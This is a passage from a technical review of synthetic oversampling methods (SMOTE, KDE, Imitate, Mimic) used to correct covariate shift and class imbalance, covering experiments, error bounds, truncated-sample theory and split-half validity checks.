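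That last comparison is the best evidence in either version that placement matters, because smoothing alone should have helped with random placement too. The reason the placed images helped is less clear. If the generator works within each class, as Chung and colleagues recommend for classification, interpolating between two non-black cats never produces a black one, because each pixel in the result is no darker than the darker of the two original pixels. The method may have added more images like the darkest cats and lightest dogs in the training data, which would make colour a slightly weaker clue.

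Outperforming importance weighting is also a modest result here, because weighting cannot add the missing black cats either, and it often has little effect on a large neural network that fits every training example.

### Crowdsourced samples

To collect naturally biased data, Chung and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk three cents for each item they supplied. They treated each worker as a separate source, so popular basketball players and well-known films appeared many times and others did not appear at all. The 2018 version reports four tests on such data, using simple models such as linear regression with default settings.

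| Task | Records collected | Test data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of US technology companies, from number of employees | 2,722 | All the crowdsourced records | Improvement (2018) |
| Height and weight of NBA players | 471 | All 439 active players | Improvement, most from weighting (2018); little change from KDE or SMOTE (2019) |
| Film revenue, from budget | 300 | Films released from 1995 to 2015 | Improvement from synthetic examples (2018 and 2019) |
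| College tuition fees, from ranking | 300 | 220 colleges | No improvement (2018) |

The technology test is the weakest of the four as a test of covariate shift. Chung and colleagues had no complete list of companies, so they trained on the workers' earlier answers and tested on their full set of answers. Any kind of company the workers never mentioned was missing from the test data too. The experiment shows whether the method can anticipate what the same workers will name later, which is a narrower goal than representing all companies.

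The NBA test has a proper reference, a full list of active players. But if weight rises roughly linearly with height, a linear model has nearly the right form, and a sample with too many famous players does it little harm, so there may have been little error to correct. In the film test, the workers named films from 1995 to 2018, while the test films stopped at 2015. Chung and colleagues chose these periods to increase the shift, noting that budgets and revenues changed a lot over time. If the amount earned by films with a given budget also changed, then p(y|x) changed, and the improvement may not reflect covariate shift alone.

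The 2018 paper reports contradictory results for the college data. According to the main text, the synthetic examples did at least as well as the original data in all four tests, but according to the chart's caption, the techniques did worse on the college data.

### What a smaller generalisation gap means

Several of the reported benefits are reductions in the generalisation gap, not in test error. Chung and colleagues write Δ for the model's average loss on the missing examples. Let E_S and E_T be the training and test errors, and let n_S, n_U and n_T be the numbers of training, missing and test examples. If every training example is also in the test set, and each example counts once, then

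E_T = (n_S/n_T) · E_S + (n_U/n_T) · Δ.

Subtracting E_S from both sides gives the gap:

G = E_T − E_S = (n_U/n_T) · (Δ − E_S).

The gap is the fraction of test examples missing from the training data (half, in this illustration) multiplied by how much worse the model does on them than on the training examples. It shrinks if the model gets better on the missing examples, but also if it gets worse on the training examples.

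| Model | Training error | Error on missing examples | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original data | 6 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Better on missing examples, unchanged on the rest | 6 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Better on missing examples, worse on the rest | 9 | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The last two models in the table both have a gap of 1, but only the first of them is more accurate overall. In the last row, the training error rises from 6 to 9 while the test error stays at 10, so the gap falls from 4 to 1 without any overall improvement. Chung and colleagues use G to approximate Δ in their evaluation. This can be misleading, since the two models have the same gap but errors of 8 and 11 on the missing examples.

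The 2019 NBA result resembles the last row. Oversampling with KDE or SMOTE gave about the same test error as using the original data. KDE had the smallest gap between training and test error, so its training error must have been higher.

This would be likely even if the synthetic examples were useless. Least squares picks the line with the lowest squared error on the training data, so any correction that moves the line raises that error. Calculating the training error on the enriched data would not avoid the problem, because KDE adds noise that no line can fit. In both cases training error rises, so the gap between training and test error shrinks if test error stays the same.

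Chung and colleagues value a small gap because it makes the training error a better guide to performance in deployment. That could keep a modeler without test data from being overconfident. But the modeler needs the missing test data to tell whether the gap has closed. The predictions for NBA players were also no more accurate than before.

### Is the harm small at worst?

In 2018, Chung and colleagues wrote that all their techniques sometimes fail and can do worse than using the original data. As a rule of thumb, they suggested trying SMOTE whenever a modeller suspects a shift. By 2019 they had concluded that synthetic examples usually reduce performance "by at most a small amount" and often improve it significantly. This matters because a modeller who cannot check for a shift needs a correction that is safe when there is none.

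Theory only partly supports the claim. When there is no shift and the counts are accurate, the method amounts to conservative oversampling, but smoothing can still increase the error.

The experimental support is thin. The 2019 version reports results for four datasets, two of which have artificial bias, and no longer includes the college data. Even if the method did serious damage on one problem in four, four independent tests would have a 32% chance of showing none. The simple models are another limitation. A more flexible model could fit wrong labels more closely than a straight line, which has few parameters for a small number of bad examples to disturb.

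### Later tests of KDE and SMOTE

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication of the whole method, including the duplicate counts. Two later studies test KDE or SMOTE on samples with a biased mix of inputs. In both, the researchers knew the correct mix, so the results apply only to the generators.

In *Data Augmentation for Imbalanced Regression* (2023), Stocksieker, Pommeret and Charpentier simulated a population of 10,000 in which y follows a sine curve in x, plus noise. Their biased training sample of 1,000 had too few cases at the lowest and highest values of x. They generated synthetic points, then resampled them so that x had the same distribution as in the population. For comparison, they resampled the real examples in the same way, which is random oversampling guided by importance weights.

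The table gives 100 times the root mean squared error on representative test data for three kinds of model. The percentages are changes in error relative to the biased sample.

| Training data | Additive model | Random forest | Spline model (MARS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative sample | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Biased sample | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Real examples, resampled | 13 (−4%) | 16 (+4%) | 14 (−16%) |
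| KDE | 22 (+64%) | 22 (+44%) | 20 (+20%) |
| KDE within clusters | 13 (−2%) | 15 (−2%) | 13 (−20%) |
| SMOTE | 13 (−0.3%) | 16 (+6%) | 14 (−13%) |
| SMOTE within clusters | 11 (−16%) | 15 (−5%) | 14 (−18%) |

Plain KDE increased the additive model's avoidable squared error roughly fivefold, which is far more than "a small amount". This excludes the error of about 10 that comes from noise in the test labels. The KDE bandwidth was set by a rule of thumb based on the spread of the whole sample, and was too wide for a curve that rises and falls within that range.

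Clustering the data and fitting a generator to each cluster removed most of the damage. Chung and colleagues' buckets might have a similar effect.

Among the methods that generate synthetic values, SMOTE within clusters performed best, with an error of 11 for the additive model, compared with 13 for resampled real examples. When Stocksieker and colleagues repeated the simulation on 100 biased samples, resampling and the clustered versions of KDE and SMOTE generally helped the additive and spline models. None of the corrections helped the random forest, whose predictions stayed flat at the edges of the data.

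The second test used insurance data for 100,000 drivers and a training sample in which those who drove more than 10,000 miles a year were made rare. Error was measured as the distance between each model's predicted claim rates and those of a model fitted to the rest of the population. Resampling real examples cut the error of two additive models from 6.2 to 2.6 and from 10.9 to 2.5. KDE cut the errors only to 4.1 and 5.3, clearly worse than resampling. Adding noise within clusters gave 2.4 and 2.5, about the same as resampling.

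The random forest was an exception, as its error fell from 14.1 to 13.3 with resampling and to 12.6 with ROSE, a form of KDE that adds independent noise to each variable. Synthetic values can therefore reduce error more than repeated ones for some models, but a modeller would need representative data to identify those models.

SMOTE did worse in a study of health data. In *An evaluation of synthetic data augmentation for mitigating covariate bias*, Juwara, El-Hussuna and El Emam (2024) removed between 15% and 95% of one group from the training data and kept the test set unbiased. In some experiments they removed people from the group at random, and in others the removal depended on a second feature, such as marital status. They then applied several corrections and fitted a logistic regression to each version of the data.

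They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They also checked the estimated odds ratio, which compares the odds of the outcome between the two groups when the other features are equal. The table shows the results after they randomly removed half the group, in simulated data and in a Canadian health survey of 63,522 people.

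| Training data | AUC, simulation | Odds ratio, simulation | AUC, survey | Odds ratio, survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 0.72 | 1.25 | 0.70 | 1.58 |
| Biased data | 0.71 | 1.49 | 0.70 | 1.61 |
| Random oversampling | 0.71 | 1.45 | 0.70 | 1.59 |
| SMOTE | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 1.85 |
| Tree-based generator | 0.71 | 1.24 | 0.70 | 1.59 |

In the simulation, SMOTE moved the odds ratio to the wrong side of 1, so the group with higher odds appeared to have lower odds. For these two datasets, Juwara and colleagues report results for three types of removal at 15%, 50% and 80%, or 18 settings in all. SMOTE gave a lower AUC than the uncorrected data in ten settings and a higher AUC in none. Random oversampling raised AUC by 0.01 in six settings and lowered it by 0.01 in one.

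Interpolation works poorly on binary features, which made up most of the simulated data, so SMOTE might do better on continuous data. There was also little accuracy to recover, since with half the group missing, the uncorrected model's AUC was at most 0.01 below that of a model trained on the full data.

The tree-based generator in the last row is Juwara and colleagues' own method, which produces each feature in turn from the ones before it. It came closest to the full data overall when at most half the group was missing. When 80% or more was missing, no method was consistently best.

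Another learned generator had a much larger effect in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*. The experiment removed 80% of the female patients from data on sepsis and tested predictions on women. Adding generated records cut the average error for heart rate from 12.1 to 6.2, compared with 6.5 for the full real data, but hardly changed the error for respiratory rate. The reported comparison does not include duplicates of the remaining women's records, so the improvement may be partly or entirely due to giving women more weight.

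Few experiments test synthetic oversampling on biased samples because SMOTE research has mostly addressed class imbalance. Intharah and colleagues note that a 2018 review of SMOTE listed dataset shift as an open challenge. According to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), research on shifted test data has mostly used images and text. TableShift, a benchmark of 15 classification tasks on tabular data, mainly compares model architectures and general methods for making models robust.

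*Curvature Enhanced Data Augmentation for Regression* (2025) tests generated examples on five datasets with shifted test data, including crime figures from states absent from the training data. On one dataset, its method, which is neither KDE nor SMOTE, improved on the second-best result by 1% for average error and 8% for the worst case.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares nine large pretrained models on three of the TableShift datasets. All nine did worse on the shifted data, with gaps between 0.003 and 0.060. Those datasets would suit a direct test of KDE and SMOTE against simply repeating existing samples, though some of their shifts may also change p(y|x).

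## Filling gaps by assuming the shape of the population

Without deployment data or useful duplicates, a modeller can still estimate what is missing by assuming a shape for the full population. If heights should follow a bell curve and the histogram of a sample stops abruptly at 180 centimetres, tall people are probably missing, and the modeller can estimate how many from the rest of the curve. Katharina Dost and colleagues automated this idea in Imitate (2020) and extended it in Mimic (2022). Both methods can put examples well inside an empty region, whereas KDE and SMOTE barely reach into it. Whether those examples resemble real cases depends on the assumed shape.

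### How Imitate fills a gap

Imitate assumes that each class follows a single normal (Gaussian) distribution. *Combatting over-specialization bias in growing chemical databases* (2023), a later paper by the same team, and the documentation of *Imitate* describe the steps:

1. Split the data by class.
2. Apply independent component analysis, which finds new axes along which the data vary independently. It favours directions in which the data look least Gaussian, so a cut through the data tends to show up on one of them.
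3. Estimate the density along each axis with a histogram or KDE.
4. Fit a Gaussian curve to the bin heights by least squares, giving taller bins more weight.
5. Generate points wherever the curve is higher than the data.
6. Transform the points back to the original features and label them with their class.

Suppose a population of 1,000 follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the sources miss everyone above 1, leaving 841 people. If the histogram is perfectly smooth, a standard normal curve scaled to 1,000 people matches every occupied bin. The empty bins above 1 have a height of zero, so they get no weight and do not lower the curve. The curve exceeds the data only above 1, by a total of 159 people, which is the number the sources missed.

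An ordinary normal fit to the same 841 values would have a mean of −0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.79, because it assumes that high values are absent from the population as well as the sample. KDE would do little better. Of 159 points generated with the normal reference bandwidth, only four or five would be above 1.

With several axes, the published code can put the points in the wrong place because it generates as many points as the largest gap on any axis and draws each coordinate independently. Suppose the population has two independent standard normal features and the sources miss anyone above 1 on either. Of the 292 people missing, about 133 are above 1 on the first feature only, 133 on the second only and 25 on both. Each axis has a gap of 133, so the code generates 133 points and uses all of them to fill both gaps. Each axis then looks Gaussian on its own, but every generated point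 is above 1 on both features, where only 25 people are missing, and the other two regions stay empty.

### Mimic and the experiments

Mimic allows several Gaussian clusters per class. It starts with many small clusters and applies Imitate to the largest. If the fitted curve shows a gap, Mimic first tries to fill it with real points from other clusters and refits the curve after each successful transfer. Once all the clusters have grown this way, it merges those that overlap and generates points for the remaining gaps. The *Mimic* documentation calls the method slow and "substantially less powerful" than Imitate, and recommends it only to users who are certain their data contain several clusters.

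Dost and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated data and on five real datasets. They biased each real dataset by splitting it at a threshold on one feature and keeping the larger part. They then trained decision trees, random forests and support vector machines on the biased, augmented and unbiased data, and tested them all on unbiased data. Their score was

(augmented accuracy − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy).

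If the bias lowers accuracy from 84% to 80% and the generated points raise it to 82%, the score is 50%.

On simulated data, Mimic's improvement reached 50% when the clusters were well separated. Imitate did well with one cluster per class, but its performance fell rapidly as the number of clusters grew. On most of the real datasets, Mimic improved accuracy, usually by more than the alternatives. One exception was a dataset on spinal disorders, where Mimic did not improve the support vector machine after the split had removed 70% of the larger class. When the data had no bias, Mimic generated far fewer points, and none once the noise had been removed. Dost and colleagues describe the gains in accuracy as small, because the methods are conservative and often correct only part of a bias.

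These tests suit the methods because splitting at a threshold creates the kind of sharp edge that Imitate searches for. The alternatives were also variants of the same approach. Without a comparison with random oversampling, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the positions of the new points and how much from the change in class proportions.

### When the population really ends at the cut

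Now suppose the population has only 841 members, none above 1, perhaps because 1 is a physical limit. The data are the same as before, so Imitate again adds 159 cases, but this time they correspond to no members of the population.

The effect on a model can be large even if every generated point has the correct label. One example is fitting a straight line to data where y = x², with and without the extra 159 points.

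| True population | Mean squared error without the added points | With the added points |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, continuing beyond 1 | 3.44 | 2.00 |
| Ends at 1 | 0.65 | 1.42 |

The correction cuts the error by two fifths if the population continues beyond 1, but more than doubles it if the population ends there. The modeller has the same 841 examples in both cases, so cannot tell from them which row applies.

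Dost and colleagues defend their assumption partly by arguing that normal distributions are common in nature. They attribute this to the central limit theorem, under which a sum of many small independent effects tends towards a bell curve. That is a reasonable argument for height, but not for income or for age in a study with an age limit.

Both methods also add no points if a Gaussian fits the data poorly. The threshold has to be lenient, because biased data would not fit a Gaussian well even if the population did. *Combatting over-specialization bias in growing chemical databases* acknowledges that the check will probably miss populations that are only roughly Gaussian. In the example, the curve fits every occupied bin perfectly, so no check of those bins could reject it.

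The second row of the table is a counterexample to the last defence, that a wrong assumption does little harm because smoothing a distribution improves the data anyway. According to the same paper, the methods cannot account for natural boundaries, which is one reason why its own method, Cancels, selects real chemical compounds instead of generating artificial ones. The *Imitate* documentation offers an option to set limits on each feature, which could help a modeller who knows that the population ends at 1, but the published code for that option uses an undefined attribute (`ica`), so it would fail.

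### Why the data cannot settle the question

Assuming a normal population is not enough either. Here are three populations that produce the same distribution of observed values:

| Population | Chance that a member enters the data | Observed | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 841 people, standard normal but ending at 1 | 1 | 841 | 0 |
| 1,000 people, standard normal | 1 up to x = 1, then 0 | 841 | 159 |
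| 2,000 people, normal with standard deviation 2 | exp(−3x²/8) up to x = 1, then 0 | 841 | 1,159 |

In the third population, people become harder to reach the further they are from the average, which makes the visible part look like a narrower bell curve. Imitate gives the right answer only if the population is normal and part of the range is evenly covered. If the same gradual selection applied with no cut at 1, the observed data would be exactly standard normal, so Imitate would add nothing even though half of the population was missing.

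To justify making an assumption, Dost and colleagues cite *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014). That paper proves that a biased sample alone determines p(y|x) if and only if selection is independent of y given x. Otherwise, no procedure can recover p(y|x) without further assumptions, however large the sample. For example, suppose half of the people with a given x are ill, and the sources include 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. Then 75% of the observed people with that x are ill. The data would be the same if 75% of all people with that x were ill and selection were unrelated to illness.

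Under covariate shift, selection depends only on x, so the theorem is less discouraging than the citation makes it seem. Only the mix of cases, p(x), and the labels in regions without data remain undetermined, and Imitate fills in both by assumption.

### What a known family of distributions makes possible

Statisticians have long studied truncated samples, in which cases outside some set are unrecorded and nobody knows how many there were. In 1897 Francis Galton analysed the times of American trotting horses that had qualified for registration by covering a mile in at most two and a half minutes. No one had recorded the slower horses. Galton assumed that the times of all the horses were normally distributed and estimated the mean and standard deviation of that distribution from the fast horses.

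Daskalakis, Gouleakis and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Statistics, in High Dimensions, from Truncated Samples*, proved that this works with many features if the modeller knows which set is visible. The density of a visible case is its normal density divided by the probability of the whole visible set, S:

p(x | x in S) = N(x; μ, Σ) / N(S; μ, Σ).

Their algorithm searches for the mean μ and covariance Σ that make the observed sample most likely. At each step it draws artificial cases from its current estimate, discards those outside S, and adjusts the estimate according to how the rest differ from the real data. With d features and a target error of ε, it needs on the order of d²/ε² cases, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the same rate as without truncation, provided the visible share of the population is at least some fixed minimum.

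The constants still matter in practice. With 841 people visible below a known cut-off of 1, the estimate of 159 missing people has a standard error of about 28 by the standard large-sample formula. If the cut-off were −1, only 159 of the 1,000 people would be visible, and the standard error would be about 1,100, more than the 841 actually missing, because a short piece of one tail gives little information about the rest of a bell curve.

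If the visible set is unknown and can have any form, even an unlimited sample is not enough to estimate the population accurately. Daskalakis and colleagues show that when the set contains half of the population, no method can guarantee an estimate within 0.25 of the truth in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. The third population above suggests why, because a set made of very many tiny intervals, packed more densely near the average, would be almost impossible to distinguish from gradual selection.

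Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis (2019), in *Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation*, showed that the normal distribution can be recovered when the unknown set belongs to a family of limited complexity, such as intervals. They estimate the set as the least probable member of the family that contains all the data. But for very complex families, the sample needed to locate the mean to within one standard deviation can grow as 2^(d/2), where d is the number of features. With 50 features, that is about 33 million cases, up to a constant factor.

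Later work goes beyond normal distributions. *Efficient Learning of Truncated Boolean Product Distributions* (2026) cites results for several other families and covers yes/no features, which Imitate cannot handle. *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) gives an algorithm for data in which cases are missing because of their label. The algorithm requires that the true relation is linear with normal noise and that the visible labels fall in a limited number of intervals. Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem rules out recovery when cases are missing because of their label, unless further assumptions are made, and the linear relation with normal noise provides those assumptions.

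Kaltenpoth and Vreeken (2023), in *Identifying Selection Bias from Observational Data*, prove that sampling bias in the form of a straight cut can be detected from one dataset if the population belongs to an exponential family, such as the normal distributions. Under certain conditions, it can also be detected if the population has a suitable symmetry and the cut removes less than half of it. They tested this on penguin measurements by keeping the lightest 80% of each species. Using features such as bill and flipper length, their methods found almost the same boundary as a classifier that used information about which penguins were missing.

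Uniform distributions with different ranges do not form an exponential family, so the first of these results does not apply to the earlier example of evenly spread inputs that stop at 1.

Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*, state that estimating the average effect of a treatment requires any two populations allowed by the assumptions to produce different observed data if they differ in that effect. This requirement is met, for example, when the logarithm of the density is a polynomial and every case is either certain to be visible or certain to be hidden. A polynomial known exactly on one stretch is known everywhere, so the visible part of the density determines the rest. But a finite sample gives only an estimate of the observed distribution, and small errors in the visible part can become large ones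 beyond it.

### Where the labels come from

Like Chung and colleagues' method, Imitate and Mimic label each generated point by class, which can go wrong even when no data are missing. Suppose we have data on all 1,000 members of the standard normal population, and everyone above 1 is ill and everyone else is healthy. The healthy class ends at 1 because of how illness is defined, not because of the sources. Imitate still adds 159 healthy people above 1, where all 159 real people are ill, so the apparent risk of illness there falls from 100% to 50%.

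A perfect fit to the ill class would add 841 ill people with x below 1, and illness would then be unrelated to x. In practice, 159 points in one tail may barely constrain the fitted curve.

The code treats every distinct label as a separate class, so numerical labels need a different method. A modeller could fit one Gaussian to the features and y together, but in a joint Gaussian the average of y for a given x is always a linear function of x. If the true relationship is y = x², the generated labels would follow a straight line on average, the same wrong form that caused the original error.

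Even when every class is Gaussian, the generated points may be unnecessary. The log odds between two Gaussian classes are a quadratic function of the features, so a logistic regression that includes the features' squares and products has the right form. Under covariate shift, a large biased sample is enough to fit that model without correction. Generated points could still help a model of another form, such as the decision trees in Dost and colleagues' experiments, but the labels they add in an empty region are extrapolated from the same quadratic.

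## What studies of class imbalance show about SMOTE and KDE

Most of the evidence on SMOTE and KDE comes from studies of class imbalance, in which researchers add synthetic examples of a rare class until the two classes are about equal in size. Correcting covariate shift is a different task, and only some of the results apply to it.

### A different kind of shift

Balancing the classes treats the problem as prior probability shift, in which the class proportions change but p(x|y) does not. Xia and Klusowski (2026) explicitly take this approach in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*. They train the model on data from the real, imbalanced population but judge it on a hypothetical population in which each class makes up half of the cases. Balancing deliberately changes p(y|x), which a correction for covariate shift should leave unchanged.

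Suppose one feature is normally distributed in both classes with a standard deviation of 1, the class means are 2 apart, and the rare class makes up 10% of the population. By Xia and Klusowski's formula, the best classifier for the real population misses 54% of the rare cases and misclassifies 7% of all cases. The best classifier for the balanced population misses 16% of the rare cases but misclassifies 16% of the real population. Which is better depends on how much worse a missed rare case is than a false alarm.

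Moving the decision threshold can have the same effect as balancing the classes, because the odds in the two populations differ only by a constant factor. It cannot replace a correction for covariate shift in this way, because the correct probabilities are the same in both populations.

Oversampling for class imbalance and for covariate shift both require imitating a group from a few real examples. If the training examples in a sparsely sampled region are representative of the deployment cases there, results on how well a generator imitates a rare class also apply to that region. Labeling the synthetic examples is harder under covariate shift, because a sparse region usually contains several classes or a range of target values, while synthetic examples of a rare class all have the same label.

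### Error bounds for random oversampling, SMOTE and KDE

Excess risk is a model's average loss minus the lowest achievable loss, here on the balanced population. Let N be the number of real examples, J the number of synthetic ones, π₀ the share of the common class and b the largest possible loss. Xia and Klusowski prove that, with high probability, excess risk is at most

12R + 4b · TV + 28b · |Nπ₀/(N + J) − 1/2| + a sampling term of order b/√(N + J).

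R measures how easily the model family can fit random noise, given N + J real examples from the balanced population. R and the sampling term together represent the ideal case. TV is the total variation distance between the generator's distribution and the true distribution of the rare class. The third term is the penalty for adding the wrong number of points.

With 900 common and 100 rare examples, the modeller can count the labels and see that balancing the classes takes 800 synthetic rare examples. Under covariate shift, the modeller has to estimate how many to add, for instance from duplicates. If the estimate is always half the correct number, the resulting error stays the same size however large the dataset becomes.

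The bound is useless for random oversampling, which puts all its points on existing examples, and for SMOTE with two or more features, which puts them on lines between examples. A continuous distribution gives those points and lines zero probability, so TV is 1. Xia and Klusowski therefore treat these methods separately. With N₁ rare examples, they show that random oversampling does no worse, up to logarithmic factors, than training on 2N₁ real examples from the balanced population. The bound for SMOTE has the same terms plus

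LD · [6(k/N₁)^(1/d) + (k · 5^d + 1)/√N₁],

where k is the number of neighbours, d the number of features, L a limit on how quickly the loss can change with x, and D a limit on the size of the inputs. For KDE, the general bound applies, and TV shrinks like N₁^(−2/(d + 4)) if the true density is smooth enough to have two derivatives.

The table shows how these rates depend on the number of features when there are 1,000 rare examples. It leaves out the constants, which differ between the methods, so comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons between columns.

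| Features | SMOTE's extra term, N₁^(−1/d) | KDE's distance, N₁^(−2/(d + 4)) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

With ten features, halving SMOTE's term takes about 1,000 times as many rare examples. In a thin region, the term depends on the number of real examples there, which may be 100 or fewer. With 100 examples and ten features, the term is 0.63.

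These are upper limits, so a larger one does not prove a larger error. For k = 5, ten features and 1,000 examples, the second part of SMOTE's extra term, (k · 5^d + 1)/√N₁, exceeds a million, which cannot be a realistic estimate of a bounded loss. The bound also requires a loss that changes smoothly with x, so it does not apply to decision trees or random forests.

Xia and Klusowski's simulations are more direct evidence. They drew two normally distributed classes in proportions of 90:10, kept the overall separation between them constant as they added features, and fitted logistic regressions after SMOTE and after random oversampling. SMOTE did worse than random oversampling in nearly every simulation, and the ratio of its excess risk to that of random oversampling rose with the number of features. When the number of features was moderately large, the ratio also rose with the sample size.

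One likely reason is the loss of variance that Blagus and Lusa described, which makes the rare class look more compact than it is. More data reduces the error of random oversampling but hardly changes this distortion. The comparison also favors random oversampling because logistic regression has exactly the right form for these data and gains little from smoothing.

### When KDE's smoothing helps

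For general models, the error bounds of Ahmad and colleagues grow with the KDE bandwidth h, so they favour adding as little noise as possible. A second theorem in the same paper leads to different advice for kernel classifiers, which estimate the density of each class around x and choose the class with the higher density. The part of that bound that depends on h is, apart from constants,

1/√(n₁h^d) + h²,

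where n₁ is the number of rare examples. The first term reflects chance variation, because a narrow bump reaches few examples. The second is the bias from smoothing too much. Scott's rule, which is the normal reference rule apart from a constant close to 1, makes h proportional to n₁^(−1/(d + 4)) and balances the two.

SMOTE with five neighbours, the default, corresponds to a bandwidth h of about n₁^(−1/d), which keeps n₁h^d at about 1 for every sample size. With four features, increasing n₁ from 100 to 10,000 cuts the bound's first term from 0.32 to 0.10 under Scott's rule, but leaves it at about 1 under SMOTE's equivalent bandwidth. The bound therefore does not guarantee that a kernel classifier trained on SMOTE's default output approaches the best possible classifier as n₁ grows.

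Ahmad and colleagues compared KDE with SMOTE on simulated data with 1,000 training examples and two or four features. They measured the average of the two classes' error rates over 50 repeats. Kernel and nearest-neighbour classifiers did better with KDE than with SMOTE. In one simulation, SMOTE worked best for the nearest-neighbour classifier with k between 45 and 60, far above the usual 5. Logistic regression gave almost the same results whatever the generator or its settings.

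The study also compared oversampling with a nearest-neighbour classifier that used the original data and a lower threshold for predicting the rare class. KDE consistently beat this alternative in two of the simulations, so its benefit there went beyond moving the threshold. In other simulations, the two were about equal. The simulated features were normal or came from normal clusters, which suits KDE with a normal kernel. With nearest neighbours, KDE and SMOTE performed similarly on four of five real datasets, and SMOTE was consistently better on the fifth, about abalone.

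These experiments did not include random oversampling. The omission matters particularly for nearest neighbours, because random oversampling makes identical copies of points, whereas KDE spreads them out. This spreading could also help in a sparsely sampled region under covariate shift, but it would not make up for parts of the region that are missing from the sample.

### Checking synthetic points against their parents

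A common way to check a synthetic point is to find its nearest real neighbour in the training data and count the point as valid if that neighbour belongs to the rare class. Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026) argue in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* that this check "cannot fail". SMOTE puts each point between two rare examples, its parents, so the distance to the nearer parent is at most half the distance between the two. The point therefore passes unless an example of the common class is even closer. Collecting more data does not help, because the distances to the parents and to other examples shrink at the same rate.

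Most oversampling methods can fail the old check. Hassanat and colleagues audited 91 methods, and only 30 passed it on the Pima diabetes dataset. SMOTEFUNA, an earlier method from the same research group, cannot fail it, because it keeps a synthetic point only if the point's nearest real neighbour is in the rare class.

Hassanat and colleagues instead propose a split-half test. It randomly divides each class into halves A and B, generates synthetic points from A alone, and finds each point's nearest neighbour in B. The score, which they call invalidity, is the fraction of synthetic points whose nearest neighbour belongs to the common class, averaged over five splits. With enough data in B, it approaches the average probability that a real case at the synthetic point's location would belong to the common class. They set the pass mark at 0.10.

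To validate the split-half test, the researchers removed real rare cases from four datasets before generating synthetic points, then scored those points against the removed cases. The split-half scores differed from this reference by 0.04 to 0.05 on average, while the old check was off by 0.13 to 0.59. SMOTEFUNA got a perfect score of zero on the old check, but the split-half test classified 31%, 49% and 88% of its points as invalid on three medical datasets.

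The table gives the scores for SMOTE on six datasets. The last column shows the result of replacing synthetic rare cases with real ones in the split-half test.

| Dataset | SMOTE, old check | SMOTE, split-half test | Real rare cases, split-half test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card fraud | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Forest cover | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Diabetes (Pima) | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Heart disease (Framingham) | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
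| Deaths after lung surgery | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Road accidents | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

### Real cases fail the test too

Real rare cases miss the pass mark on all six datasets. A small example shows why. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. In a high-risk group, 60 are ill and 140 healthy; in a low-risk group, 40 are ill and 760 healthy. The healthy make up 70% of the first group and 95% of the second, so the score for a randomly chosen ill patient is

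0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.80.

Every one of these patients is genuinely ill. They score badly because illness is uncommon even where it is most likely.

Hassanat and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that they deliberately use "invalid" narrowly, to mean that a point lies where the common class dominates in deployment, however realistic the point is. Because the classes overlap, even a perfect generator has this minimum score, and a classifier performs worse when it treats such points as reliable signs of the rare class.

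That reply explains the score but does not justify 0.10 as a standard for realism, because a generator that exactly reproduced the rare class would fail it on all six datasets. A method can also lower its score by generating only the most typical rare cases. DSMOTE had the lowest invalidity on the diabetes data, 0.22, but the logistic regression trained on its output had an F1 score 0.056 below that of the best simple alternative. Comparing the scores of synthetic and real cases is more informative, and SMOTE's scores are close to those of real data.

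The pass mark has another problem under covariate shift. If half the patients in the low-risk group are missing, the right correction adds both ill and healthy patients to that group. A synthetic ill patient among mostly healthy ones is then not a mistake, as long as the proportions of ill and healthy patients are right.

Splitting the data before generating synthetic points is still a good idea under covariate shift, because otherwise the generator is judged on its own inputs. But the withheld half has the same gaps as the half used for generation, so it can't be used to check points generated in an empty region. The score is also unreliable when few rare cases remain for comparison. With only 35, it was too high by 0.28 on the diabetes data and by 0.53 on a spam dataset. The lung-surgery figures in the table have this problem, and Hassanat and colleagues estimate the true value at roughly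 0.3 to 0.55.

### Oversampling as a class weight plus distortion

A more general result in the audit describes what synthetic points do to predicted probabilities. Let π₁ be the share of the rare class, f₁(x) its true density, g(x) the density of the synthetic points and w their number relative to the original dataset. Adding them raises the amount of rare-class data at x from π₁f₁(x) to π₁f₁(x) + wg(x). The odds of the rare class at x are therefore multiplied by

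1 + (w/π₁) · g(x)/f₁(x).

If g equals f₁, the factor is (π₁ + w)/π₁ everywhere, which is equivalent to giving each rare example that weight. Dividing the predicted odds by this factor recovers the original probabilities. If g differs from f₁, the factor varies with x. Hassanat and colleagues therefore describe oversampling as a class weight plus an error term.

In the patient example, adding 800 synthetic ill patients balances the classes. The two rows below differ in how the generator divides these patients between the groups.

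| Synthetic patients, high-risk and low-risk | Predicted risk before correction | Predicted risk after dividing the odds by 9 | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480 and 320, as in the real data | 79% and 32% | 30% and 5% | 30% and 5% |
| 640 and 160, too concentrated | 83% and 21% | 36% and 3% | 30% and 5% |

A modeller with real validation data could correct the predicted risks in the second row by mapping 83% to 30% and 21% to 5%. But no such mapping works if the distortion gives two groups with different true risks the same predicted risk.

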